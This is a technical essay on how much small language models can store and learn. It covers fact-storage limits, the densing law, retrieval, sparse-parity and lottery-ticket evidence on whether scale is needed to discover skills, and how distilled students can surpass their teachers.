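If each fact takes a fixed amount of space, a new small model should store no more facts than an old one of the same size, however much better its training. Bojie Li tested this on real models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (first posted April 2026), using questions that a model can answer only from stored facts, not by reasoning.

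The 1,400 questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, since a model can't reliably write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database, and many of these ask when an institution or place was founded. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, employer or co-author. Li added the other 97 to fill out the easier tiers.

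Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing capability, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier held the questions that none of the six could answer. Li dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, since these were probably ambiguous.

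The revised version of the paper covers 201 models from 27 developers and uses 1,311 of the questions. For 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size accounted for 91% of the variance in scores. Each tenfold increase in parameters added 15.9 points. The fitted line gives scores of about 26% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 38% for one with 7 billion and 72% for one with a trillion. Some of the close fit comes from the test's design, because the tiers were defined using models of increasing size. The line predicts an individual model's size only roughly, with a 90% range of about a factor of three in either direction.

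For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variance in scores, compared with 41% for the number of parameters used per token. DeepSeek's R1 can therefore probably store many more facts than its 32-billion-parameter student, even though the two need similar compute per token.

Newer models showed no clear gain in knowledge over older models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the score at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.04 to +0.33).

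The flat trend held in every test that Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) tried in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, including adjustments for differences between developers and between model families. But when they reproduced the April version of Li's paper, they found two serious faults. They flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, and the code handled penalties for wrong answers differently from the paper's description. Correcting both faults cut the paper's size estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper and code in about four days, and agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models.

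More cautious behaviour does not seem to be hiding a real gain. Newer models often refuse questions that older ones would have attempted, and the revised scoring treats a refusal as ignorance. But the April version penalised wrong answers, which favoured models that refuse, and it showed no gain either.

The flat trend may reflect developers choosing text with fewer obscure facts, as happened with phi-4's synthetic data, rather than a limit on how much today's small models can hold. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall depends on how often a topic comes up as well as on model size. Small models do hold common facts. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), models with at least 1.4 billion parameters were right at least 85% of the time about capital cities and official languages. Across all six kinds of fact in that study, accuracy rose from 28% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion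 parameters to 64% for one with 14 billion.

### The densing law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark performance halves about every 3.3 months, which seems to contradict all this.

They began by training small reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters on one recipe, and fitted a scaling law to the loss on correct answers to benchmark questions. A second curve, fitted to stronger models, converted that loss into a benchmark score. Running the two curves backwards gives a model's effective size, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score after training on a trillion tokens. Density is then

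ρ = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model with 4 billion parameters and the score of a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models and five benchmarks of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and code. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density at each date followed the line ln ρ = At + B, with A about 0.007 per day. An update with models up to April 2025 gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a score that requires 70 billion parameters today would require about 6.5 billion in a year.

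The law is about parameters, though, and we can learn little from it about training compute. The first Llama trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to larger and better training sets. Part of the trend therefore comes from longer training runs. The fitted line also follows only the densest model at each date, which favours any model whose training data contained test questions. Distillation did not reliably increase density. Of the pruned or distilled models in the comparison, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the model it came from, perhaps because the others had too little training after compression.

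On Li's questions, doubling a model's parameters adds about 4.5 points. If the densing law applied to these questions, scores at a fixed size would rise by 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or 1.3 points a month. That is ten times the measured trend.

Both results can be right if a model can compress skills but not facts. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and a table of all their products would take about 2.2 billion bits, which is most of the capacity of a 1.3-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter. The procedure for multiplying them fits in a paragraph. Better training can move a model from something like the table to something like the procedure, which frees a lot of capacity. No such procedure gives the year a museum opened, so the model has to store it. If the year could be any of 500, that takes about 9 bits, however good the training is.

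Li tested this explanation by measuring how fast scores rose on several benchmarks among open models of equal size:

| Test | Number of models | Gain per month at equal size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |

The explanation predicts this order, although ten models are few for SimpleQA. GPQA rose fastest even though it requires facts as well as reasoning. Many of its facts are probably common in scientific writing, and a developer can choose training text that repeats them. The limit is on the total number of facts a model holds, so a small model can still learn almost any particular body of facts if it holds fewer others. The discovery claim is about skills, so a limit on facts does not refute it.

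### The best size for knowledge and for code

If storing facts takes more parameters and learning skills takes more training data, the best way to divide a training budget between the two should depend on what the model is for. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget they varied the balance between model size and training tokens to find the size that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to a test. They used 19 datasets, some testing factual knowledge and others testing code, which stood in for reasoning.

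The best model for knowledge tests was larger and trained on less text than the usual compute optimum, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more. The gap was widest at low compute budgets.

Knowledge needed a larger model than code even when Roberts and colleagues compared the two skills at the same share of relevant training text. The original training text was 58% knowledge-rich documents and only 20% code, so the models may have needed longer to see enough code. Adding code did raise the best model size for code, but it matched the best size for knowledge only when the text contained about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge. They ran this check only at the smallest budget, and code is just one kind of reasoning.

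The choice of validation set therefore affects which model size a developer chooses. At the smallest budget, switching validation sets changed the apparent best size by over 30% with the standard mixture of training text, and by almost 50% with some others. At the three largest budgets, the difference was smaller but still above 10%. Today's small models are trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, a ratio that suits code much better than general knowledge.

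### Looking facts up

A model does not have to store a fact that it can look up. In retrieval, software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. This keeps the knowledge outside the model's parameters, where it is easier to update.

*Look It Up* (2025) puts the cost of searching at about one cent per question, based on $10 per 1,000 web searches. Reading the results also takes compute, usually estimated at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads 3,000 tokens of search results uses about 1.0 × 10¹³ FLOP. A 32-billion-parameter model that answers from memory, with 100 tokens for the question and answer together, uses 6.4 × 10¹² FLOP. Lookup can therefore cancel a small model's run-time compute saving when the larger model can answer correctly from memory.

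A small model keeps its speed advantage when both models have to search. In *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), small Qwen3 models trained to use a search tool performed about as well as an ordinary Qwen3-32B on questions that require combining several facts. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter model took about 3.1 seconds per question, compared with 10.3 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Without such training, small models can be bad at using what they find. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested models on questions they had failed to answer from memory, this time giving them a passage that was certain to contain the answer. A 7-billion-parameter model got 14.6% of the questions right, a 1.5-billion-parameter model 10.0%, and a 360-million-parameter model none. The scoring required an exact match, so it may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently.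 In a pilot study with real search results, every model did better without retrieval.

Even with effective retrieval, a small model can still trail a larger one on specialist questions. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) used 250 questions about nuclear fusion driven by lasers and similar devices. Two retrieval systems raised the score of Google's Gemma 4 from 34.7 to 48.5 and 49.4. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 without retrieval and hardly improved with it. Retrieval closed about half of the gap, so missing facts were a large part of Gemma's problem but probably not all of it. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models with good retrieval approached larger systems on answers that cite sources, but their size still limited their reasoning on complex or unfamiliar questions.

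A search also needs a query. A model that has never learned that two drugs interact may see no reason to check.

### Reasoning for longer

Small models usually have fewer layers, so they can carry out fewer steps in a row before producing each token. Reasoning needs more layers than memorisation does. Basareh and colleagues cite experiments in which one attention layer was enough to memorise sequences, but reasoning took two or three. Writing out a reasoning trace compensates for a shortage of layers by spreading the steps over many tokens.

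This requires the small model to write more tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model can write about 23 tokens with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses to write one. A 20,000-token trace from the small model therefore takes as much compute as an answer of about 860 tokens from the large one, and somewhat more in practice, because attention over a long text takes extra compute. The user also waits longer, since the trace takes over three minutes at 100 tokens a second.

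The exchange often works in competition mathematics, as the VibeThinker models showed, but it can also be inefficient. R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored far below R1 on AIME 2024 even with 64 attempts at each problem, which take about 2.6 times the compute of one R1 attempt if the solutions are equally long. However, VibeThinker-1.5B showed that the student was held back by its training rather than by a fixed limit on depth.

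Longer reasoning helps much less when a model lacks the needed facts, as VibeThinker-3B's small gain on GPQA suggested. Li compared 30 models with and without their reasoning modes and found an average gain of 2.3 points on the factual questions, with individual models ranging from −11.0 to +17.3. The gain was largest on moderately obscure facts, which a model may have stored but fail to recall at first, and disappeared for the most obscure ones. OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more compute for each answer, scored only about one point higher than the standard versions in three of four comparisons.

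## Is scale needed only to discover hard skills, not to represent them?

Facts take up space in a network however well developers train it, so the claim that scale is needed only for discovery can only be true of skills. Even for skills, it combines three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: some setting of a small model's parameters performs the skill | One small model that performs it | A proof that the skill needs more capacity |
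| Transfer: training on the right data finds such a setting with little compute | A small model that learns the skill from that data, while an identical one fails without it | Repeated failure where a suitable setting is known to exist |
| Necessity: without that data, only large scale finds the skill | Small models that fail despite every reasonable method | One small model that finds the skill alone |

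No number of failed small models can prove that a small model is unable to represent a hard skill, because training may have missed the right parameters. Failures do make it more plausible that scale is needed to discover the skill, but a single small model that discovers it would refute that claim. Large models also tended to have the most data and training when they showed hard skills first, so that history, though often cited as evidence that scale is necessary, doesn't show whether size, data or training mattered.

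### A skill that is hard to find and easy to hold

Researchers can examine all three claims using a toy problem called sparse parity. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares it to a light bulb connected to a few of many switches. Flipping a connected switch always changes whether the bulb is on, and the other switches do nothing. The learner sees random settings of all the switches, along with whether the bulb is on for each setting, and has to work out which switches are connected. With 100 switches and six connections, there are 1,192,052,400 possible sets of connected switches.

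Fifty examples are enough to identify the right set of switches. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so the chance that even one wrong set still fits all 50 is about one in a million. Finding the right set is hard because a learner that has found five of the six switches still predicts the bulb correctly only half of the time, no better than guessing. Gradient training improves a network through small changes that each lower the loss, and here almost no small change lowers it.

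A very small network can represent the skill once it has been found. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-layer transformer that solves the problem. Its attention picks out the six connected switches, and 28 neurons then compute whether an odd or even number of them are on.

Panigrahi and colleagues also trained simpler networks on the problem. The teacher had one layer of 50,000 neurons (about 5 million parameters), and the student had one layer of 100 (about 10,000 parameters). Training ran for 20 million steps, with a new random example at each step. The teacher's accuracy barely changed for the first 9.7 million steps, then rose sharply over the next million or so.

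The student learned more slowly than the teacher, whether it trained on the true labels alone or on the finished teacher's outputs. The researchers then had the student learn from one earlier copy of the teacher for its first million steps before switching to the finished one. The student reached 100% accuracy when the earlier copy was saved at 10.2 million steps, in the middle of the breakthrough, but not when it was saved at 9.7 million or 10.8 million steps, at the start and end. When the student trained on a series of copies saved 100,000 steps apart, one after another, it learned as fast as the teacher had.

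So a small network can represent this skill and learn it from the right data, but that data came from a half-trained teacher that still made many mistakes.

### Why the finished teacher added nothing

Distillation normally adds information through the probabilities the teacher assigns to wrong answers. But sparse parity has only two possible answers, and a fully trained teacher assigns the correct one a probability of almost 1. Its output is therefore almost identical to the true label, which the student already had.

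The half-trained teacher's mistakes are informative because its predictions correlate with each of the six connected switches separately, whereas the true labels do not correlate with any single switch. A student can therefore look for the connected switches one at a time among 100, instead of searching 1.19 billion possible sets of six. The correlations fade as the teacher finishes learning. Panigrahi and colleagues set the temperature so low that the teacher's outputs were practically plain labels, so the useful information must come from which examples the teacher gets wrong.

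More complicated skills may need several such copies. When the researchers arranged parity problems in a decision tree, where each answer determined which problem came next, one intermediate copy was no longer enough, but two well-chosen copies got the student to 100%. The method also worked on text from an artificial grammar. The best copy there came from a point in training when the teacher's loss was falling quickly and the teacher relied most on neighbouring words. On Wikipedia and books, a small version of BERT filled in missing words more accurately after learning from a series of copies. These language tests are closer to real language than the switches are, but filling in missing words is very different from solving hard problems.

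The trained teacher still contains the answer, but random labelled examples are a poor way to extract it. Anyone who can run the teacher can instead flip the switches one at a time and see which flips change its output, which takes about 100 trials.

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, makes this difference precise. An ordinary learner sees only examples and their labels, while a distiller in this theory has the whole source model, including its weights. Suppose models of the smaller kind can match the source model as closely as anyone likes. Then about

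log(1/δ)/ε

examples are enough to find one that disagrees with the source on at most a fraction ε of inputs, with a probability of failure of δ. For 1% disagreement and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 460 examples, up to a constant factor. The number does not grow with the complexity of either model, because the distiller already knows the function and needs examples only to learn which inputs are common.

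This strongly supports easy transfer, but only if examples are the scarce resource. The theorem gives no efficient way to find the small model, so the search could still take enormous compute. It also assumes that a good match exists. When the small model can only approximate the source, the number of examples needed may be very large, and in some cases no finite number is enough. Boix-Adserà gives an efficient algorithm for one special case, in which a network has learned a decision tree and the tree's intermediate results can be read from the network's neurons by weighted sums.

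Developers who distil a closed language model have no access to its weights, but they can choose what to ask it. This is closer to testing chosen inputs than to collecting random examples.

### Why the lower bound is not a forecast

Theorists have proved that the number of examples gradient training needs to learn sparse parity grows at least as fast as d^(k−1), where d is the number of inputs and k is the number that matter. With 100 inputs and six that matter, d^(k−1) is 100⁵, or 10 billion. Yet the teacher's breakthrough came after about 10 million examples, a thousandth as many.

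There is no contradiction, because the bound describes how the difficulty grows and leaves out constant factors. It also applies to narrow networks, with a width of around 2^k, or 64 neurons. The teacher was 50,000 neurons wide. Panigrahi and colleagues give a more explicit version, adapted from Edelman and colleagues, in which learning fails for at least one choice of switches if

T ≤ ½ × C(d,k) × δτ²/m

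Here T is the number of training steps, C(d,k) the number of candidate sets, m the width, δ the probability of success and τ the noise in each step's estimate of how the parameters should change. Setting δ and τ to 1 makes the bound about as strict as it can be. It then rules out success in the first 6 million steps for the 100-wide student, and in the first 12,000 for the teacher. But the student had 20 million steps, so the bound does not rule out that it could have learned alone, and the teacher took almost a thousand times as many steps as the bound requires.

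The formula does show that a learner can search successfully with different combinations of width, training time, data and luck. A wider network tests more possibilities at once, a longer run tests more of them in turn, and more examples reduce the noise. A developer can also restart training many times and hope that one run succeeds. Edelman and colleagues confirmed much of this in about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 neurons. Wide networks succeeded with less data, and extra width never hurt. They also describe earlier work in which a narrow network, whose width did not depend on the number of inputs, learned sparse parity by using many more examples.

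Discovering sparse parity, then, does not require scale if "scale" means parameters. It more plausibly requires scale in the sense of total search, but that requirement would come from gradient training, not from the problem itself. Without noise, ordinary linear algebra finds the connected switches from little more than 100 examples.

### Learning from intermediate steps

A teacher who writes out the steps is a more natural source of clues than a half-trained one. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) tests this on a version of parity in which half of the inputs matter. With 32 inputs, there are about 601 million ways to choose the 16 that matter.

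In one condition, the training text gave only the inputs and the final answer. In the other, it also gave the parity of each successive pair of relevant inputs, then combined these results in pairs until one answer remained. Each of the first steps depends on only two inputs, and there are just 496 possible pairs. A transformer the size of BERT learned the task easily with the intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps.

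Since the network was the same in both conditions, its size can't explain the difference. Wies and colleagues also proved that the number of training updates needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs when the intermediate steps are available, and exponentially when they are not. With enough intermediate steps, a network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can learn some of these functions from answers alone, so a bigger model of any realistic size would not discover such skills that way either.

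The proof applies only to recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. It also requires the network to be wide, so the result concerns ease of learning and gives little evidence about how small the final model can be. The exponential result for parity covers only full gradient descent, which uses the average over all possible examples at every update. Wies and colleagues cite work showing that a model trained on small random batches can learn parities efficiently from specially designed starting parameters.

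This explains why a finished reasoning model is a useful teacher when the finished parity teacher was not. The parity teacher could output only an answer, but R1 wrote out its steps. If the argument carries over from parity to mathematics, reasoning traces help a small model by breaking one very large search into many small ones.

### Winning tickets

Pruning provides another kind of evidence that networks need to be larger during training than afterwards. Researchers had long known that they could delete more than 90% of the connections in some trained networks without losing accuracy, but training the same sparse network from the start gave worse results. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way to avoid this drop in accuracy. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their initial random values, and trained the smaller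 network.

In Frankle and Carbin's experiments on handwritten digits, a network with 21% of its original 266,000 weights reached its lowest loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6% of the weights, fewer than 10,000, it still performed about as well as the full network. The starting values were essential. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random values, accuracy began to drop when about 21% of the weights were left, compared with 2.9% when they kept the original values. They call a small network with lucky starting values a winning ticket.

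This is good evidence that a small network can represent the skill, since the small network performs the task. It also suggests that larger networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks and so are more likely to contain a lucky one. Frankle and Carbin call this an untested conjecture, but Edelman and colleagues later found something similar in sparse parity, where a few lucky neurons learned the connected inputs from fewer examples.

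The lottery ticket experiments do not show that large networks are necessary. Their method has to train the large network, usually several times, to find the small subnetwork called a winning ticket, but other methods might find a good small network without doing so. Most of the experiments used small image classifiers, and *Pixelated Butterfly* (2021) cites later work in which subnetworks reached full accuracy only if random variation in training did not change the result much. Distillation is also quite different, because R1's students received only text from their teacher, while a winning ticket keeps some of the large network's connections and their starting values.

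*Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) reached a similar practical conclusion for transformers. Larger models learned in fewer steps and less time, and they lost less accuracy when compressed. The paper therefore recommends training a large model and then compressing it heavily, even for developers with limited resources.

### When skills compete for space

The networks discussed so far each had only one thing to learn, but a language model has to learn thousands of skills from the same text. Showing that a small network can represent one skill therefore doesn't show that it can represent them all together. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on 32 tasks at once, some common and some rare. Every network was large enough to learn any single task, but the small ones failed at the rare tasks even with ten times more training.

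Their theory ranks each feature a network could learn by

utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature matters to the task

A network with room for N features learns the N highest on this list. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that the importance of each task's features falls off as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, even though a single feature would help a lot with it.

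Either a larger network, with room for a fifth feature, or a change in the data would fix this. If the rare task makes up 30% of the examples, its best feature has a utility of 0.30 and comes second on the list, so the network needs room for only two features. In this model, curation and scale are substitutes, and the phi models' textbooks can be seen as a way of moving rare lessons up the list.

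To see how the small networks failed, Huang and colleagues also withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then gave the network a batch of it. Small networks learned some of the task each time, then lost it as training on common tasks resumed. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks so well that further training on them changed little, so what they learned of the rare task could accumulate. The researchers found the same pattern when they added new tasks to the pretraining text of real language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex.

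This is the best evidence that scale is needed to discover hard skills, because it explains why an ordinary mixture of web text might teach a skill only to a large model. It also limits the claim that small models can represent those skills, since a small model may be able to hold any one of a hundred skills but not all of them at once.

Some skills may not fit in a small model. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) studies student models that must resist inputs altered to fool them. In its theoretical model, a teacher that performs well by itself harms the student if the teacher relies on a feature the student cannot represent. No training data could teach the student that feature.

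### The argument from language models

The toy problems show that all this can happen. The argument that it does happen in language models relies on evidence from small language models, and there are objections to each step.

Small models such as VibeThinker-3B already do well in mathematics and programming contests, which suggests that they can represent hard skills. One objection is that scores usually fall as student models get smaller, as they did for the models distilled from R1. But VibeThinker-1.5B scored far higher than R1's student of the same size, so a low score may only mean that nobody has yet found the right training.

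That reply works for one skill at a time. VibeThinker-3B still trails DeepSeek V3.2 on harder programming problems. Better training may close that gap too, but until it does, we can only guess that a 3-billion-parameter model could match DeepSeek V3.2 on those problems.

Another objection is that facts do not compress. This matters even though the claim is about skills, because many skills depend on knowing a lot of facts. Diagnosing a rare disease requires knowing that the disease exists as well as reasoning, and mathematicians rely on a large stock of theorems and tricks. The claim is most convincing for skills in which a few methods cover a huge number of problems, as in school competitions, and less convincing for research or medicine.

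Transfer appears to take very little compute in the published results, but every R1 student started from a base model that had already been through a large pretraining run. Training a 32-billion-parameter model once on R1's 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Pretraining a model of that size would take 160 times as much compute even at 20 tokens per parameter, and real base models train on far more text than that. R1's examples may mostly draw out mathematics that the base model already learned, as the s1 experiment suggested.

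A defender of the claim can accept this. If the base model has only 3 billion parameters, then a model of that size can represent the skill, wherever the skill came from. But to show that the right data can teach a skill with little compute, developers would have to start from random parameters. The phi-1 researchers did so and saved a great deal of compute, but writing short Python functions is a fairly easy skill. The R1 students didn't start from random parameters, so they don't test this for competition mathematics.

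*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) argues that a student can get closer to its teacher's outputs without getting better at the task. A falling distillation loss is therefore not enough to show that a skill has transferred, so it is important to test the student on new problems.

The claim that scale is necessary to discover hard skills is the weakest step in the argument. People wrote textbooks and worked solutions long before there were language models, and most of phi-1's training text was ordinary human code. If human text can supply the right data, a small model can learn these skills without a large model learning them first. Models of about a billion parameters can also rewrite web pages just as well as much larger models can, which supports this objection.

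One answer is that human text often leaves out steps, which a large model can fill in. The parity experiments suggest that including those steps can turn a hopeless task into an easy one. This is a good reason to use a strong teacher, but it doesn't make one necessary, because people could also write out the steps, at greater expense. One could also count human history as the large search that discovered mathematics. That seems fair, but then the claim is only that somebody has to do a lot of searching, which doesn't imply that any model has to be large.

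The other serious objection is that small models can improve through reinforcement learning, as did a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained without any reasoning traces from a teacher. The strength of this objection depends on whether the model discovered something or only learned to use what was already in its pretraining text.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) show how hard this question is to answer. They trained transformers to work out the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples included all the steps, and the rest gave only the answer. After pretraining, the model wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and was correct when it did. Otherwise it guessed. The usual test scores only the model's most likely response, which was a guess, so the model appeared to have learned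 nothing even after about 10 million examples.

Reinforcement learning then brought it to 100% almost at once. Out of 100 attempts, 25 include the steps and are correct, and about 37 or 38 of the 75 guesses are correct by luck. If training keeps only the correct responses, 40% of them include the steps. If the model learns to write out the steps 40% of the time, the odds of doing so double each round, and the share of correct responses that include the steps rises to 57% in the next round, then 73%.

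The model had already learned the method during pretraining, although from the outside this looks like a sudden discovery. Tsilivis and colleagues add that the model failed earlier because predicting the next token would have needed far more examples, not because of its size or depth, since even a shallow transformer can represent parity.

Small models that seem to discover skills alone may only be amplifying skills they had already learned from human text. That would keep them from being counterexamples to the claim that discovery requires scale, but the same explanation applies to large models. R1-Zero also learned from human text before its reinforcement learning, and that text certainly contained worked mathematics. If the small model's progress was only amplification, the large model's may have been too, and neither would be a clear case of discovery.

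### Parameters, data or search?

Much of the disagreement comes from using "scale" to mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the amount of search, which is the number of possibilities that training tries. These three usually grow together, so they are hard to separate in the history of large models.

Of the three, discovery seems to need search the most. In sparse parity, only a clue or a method better than gradient training avoids a search through the 1.19 billion candidates. Adding parameters is one way to do this search, since a wide network runs many searches at once. It is also much faster in practice than training for longer, because a developer can add processors to handle a wider network, but 10 million training steps must run one after another.

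A small amount of data with the right steps can replace a great deal of search. More text makes it more likely that a rare worked solution appears at all, and Tsilivis and colleagues' model could not have improved so quickly without such examples. But more text of the wrong kind does not help much, since the same model learned nothing from millions of bare answers.

Besides aiding search, parameters also keep a model from overwriting what it learned from rare examples. This matters most when one model has to learn everything from an unsorted mixture of data, and less for a specialist model, because its developers can repeat the rare examples as often as they like.

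The best comparison in real language models is still DeepSeek's. R1-Zero ended far ahead of a 32-billion-parameter model after a similar number of reinforcement learning steps. But the two models differed in pretraining data as well as size, and Qwen3-32B, which was first trained on traces from another model of its own size, later outscored both. So a larger teacher was not needed at that stage, though larger models may have helped write the pretraining text.

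A better test would compare two setups with the same base recipe and the same total compute. One would apply all the reinforcement learning to a single large model, and the other would divide it among many small models that share every correct solution they find. If the small models matched the large one, adding parameters would be just one way to get more search. If they got stuck on problems that the large model solved, size would provide something that extra attempts cannot replace.

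## Can a student pass its teacher, or only follow it?

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would be exactly as good as the teacher. When a student trains on text that its teacher wrote, its average loss is

loss = H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ student)

The entropy, H(teacher), measures the randomness in the teacher's choices, which the student can't change. Training can only shrink the KL divergence, so it pulls the student towards the teacher's mistakes as well as its skills. To do better than its teacher, a student has to fail to copy some of those mistakes or learn from something else.

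### Filtering the teacher's attempts

The most useful addition is a checker, a program that tells whether a solution is right. In mathematics it can compare the final answer with a known one, and in programming it can run tests. Suppose a teacher solves each of a set of problems in 20% of its attempts. If it makes 10 independent attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

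For 1,000 such problems, the teacher writes 10,000 solutions. About 2,000 are correct, covering about 893 problems. A developer with a perfect checker can train the student on only the correct solutions, so that it learns to imitate the teacher at its best. How much better the student does on new problems depends on how well it generalises from those solutions.

The result also depends on how the teacher's failures are spread across problems. A teacher that always solves one problem in five and never solves the rest has the same average score, but 10 attempts at each problem would still solve only 20% of them. If the teacher solves a hard problem 1% of the time, it needs about 222 attempts to reach the same 89% chance of solving it at least once.

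### A weaker teacher with more attempts

Since attempts matter so much, a small teacher that can make many may be more useful than a large one that can make few. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* with two Google models, Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. The 9-billion-parameter model can write three solutions with the compute the 27-billion-parameter model needs for one. The researchers had the smaller model write 3 or 30 solutions to each problem in MATH and the larger one write 1 or 10. They kept the solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned three models on each set.

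The table shows how much better each student did with the smaller model's solutions than with the larger model's, as a percentage of its score.

| Student | 3 solutions against 1 | 30 solutions against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | +6.0% | +5.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, learning from itself | +3.8% | +2.0% |
| Gemma2-27B, learning from the weaker model | +5.8% | +4.3% |

All the students solved fewer than half of the test problems, so each of these gains is less than three percentage points. They are still surprising, especially for Gemma2-27B, which learned more from the solutions of a model a third of its size than from its own.

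To see why, Bansal and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. If c of the M solutions to a problem are correct, they estimate the chance that k attempts include a correct one as

1 − C(M − c, k) / C(M, k)

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from M. Coverage is the average of this over all the problems. The smaller model's coverage was 11 percentage points higher with the small budget and 6 points higher with the large one. It also found roughly twice as many different correct solutions per problem.

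A second experiment used prices in place of compute, because Google does not publish the sizes of its Gemini models. In August 2024, a token from Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 35 times as much as one from the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash. Pro solved 61.1% of the problems with one attempt at each, while Flash solved 81% at least once in 35 attempts. Students trained on Flash's solutions did 11% to 32% better than those trained on Pro's. Flash still made a better training set with only five attempts per problem, which cost a seventh as much as one attempt by Pro. Prices include profit margins, though, so this is weaker evidence about compute than the Gemma experiment.

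The smaller model's advantage comes from the number of attempts. When both Gemma models wrote the same number of solutions, the larger model's were better for training. The comparison leaves out the compute for training either teacher, and it applies to problems that the smaller model can sometimes solve.

### More teachers and more rounds

A student can also learn from several teachers whose mistakes differ. In their original distillation work, Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten speech recognisers, and the average classified 61.1% of short stretches of sound correctly. One student trained on that average reached 60.8%, compared with 58.9% for a single recogniser of the same kind. Without any checker, the student beat its individual teachers but not the ten combined.

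A student trained by a single teacher can sometimes pass it. In their distillation scaling study, Busbridge and colleagues found students with a lower loss than their teacher. The law they fitted can't describe these cases, because it always predicts a student loss above the teacher's. Students may pass their teacher because its errors vary from text to text and partly cancel out, while the patterns it has right repeat.

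Reinforcement learning makes the student depend even less on its teacher, because the student generates the attempts and a checker grades them. VibeThinker-1.5B started with distillation and ended up scoring just above R1 on AIME 2024. Its teacher may have been another model, so this does not prove that it passed its teacher, but it does show that the initial distillation need not determine a student's final performance.

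Developers can then repeat the process with the improved model as the teacher. If its success rate on a hard problem rises from 1% to 10%, it needs 21 attempts instead of 222 for an 89% chance of a correct solution, so each round makes harder problems practical to solve. This is called self-distillation when the student and the teacher are the same model. Gemma2-9B gained more from its own filtered solutions than from the larger model's, and VibeThinker-3B's developers trained it on the best solutions from its own earlier stages. As with reinforcement learning, the cycle can't start on a problem that the model never solves.

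### Skills without a good checker

A checker's mistakes matter most on hard problems, where the teacher rarely succeeds. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and one in ten wrong ones. If the teacher succeeds 20% of the time, 100 attempts give 20 correct solutions and 8 wrong ones that pass, so 29% of the training set is wrong. If the teacher succeeds 1% of the time, 100 attempts give one correct solution and about 10 wrong ones that pass, so 91% of the training set is wrong.

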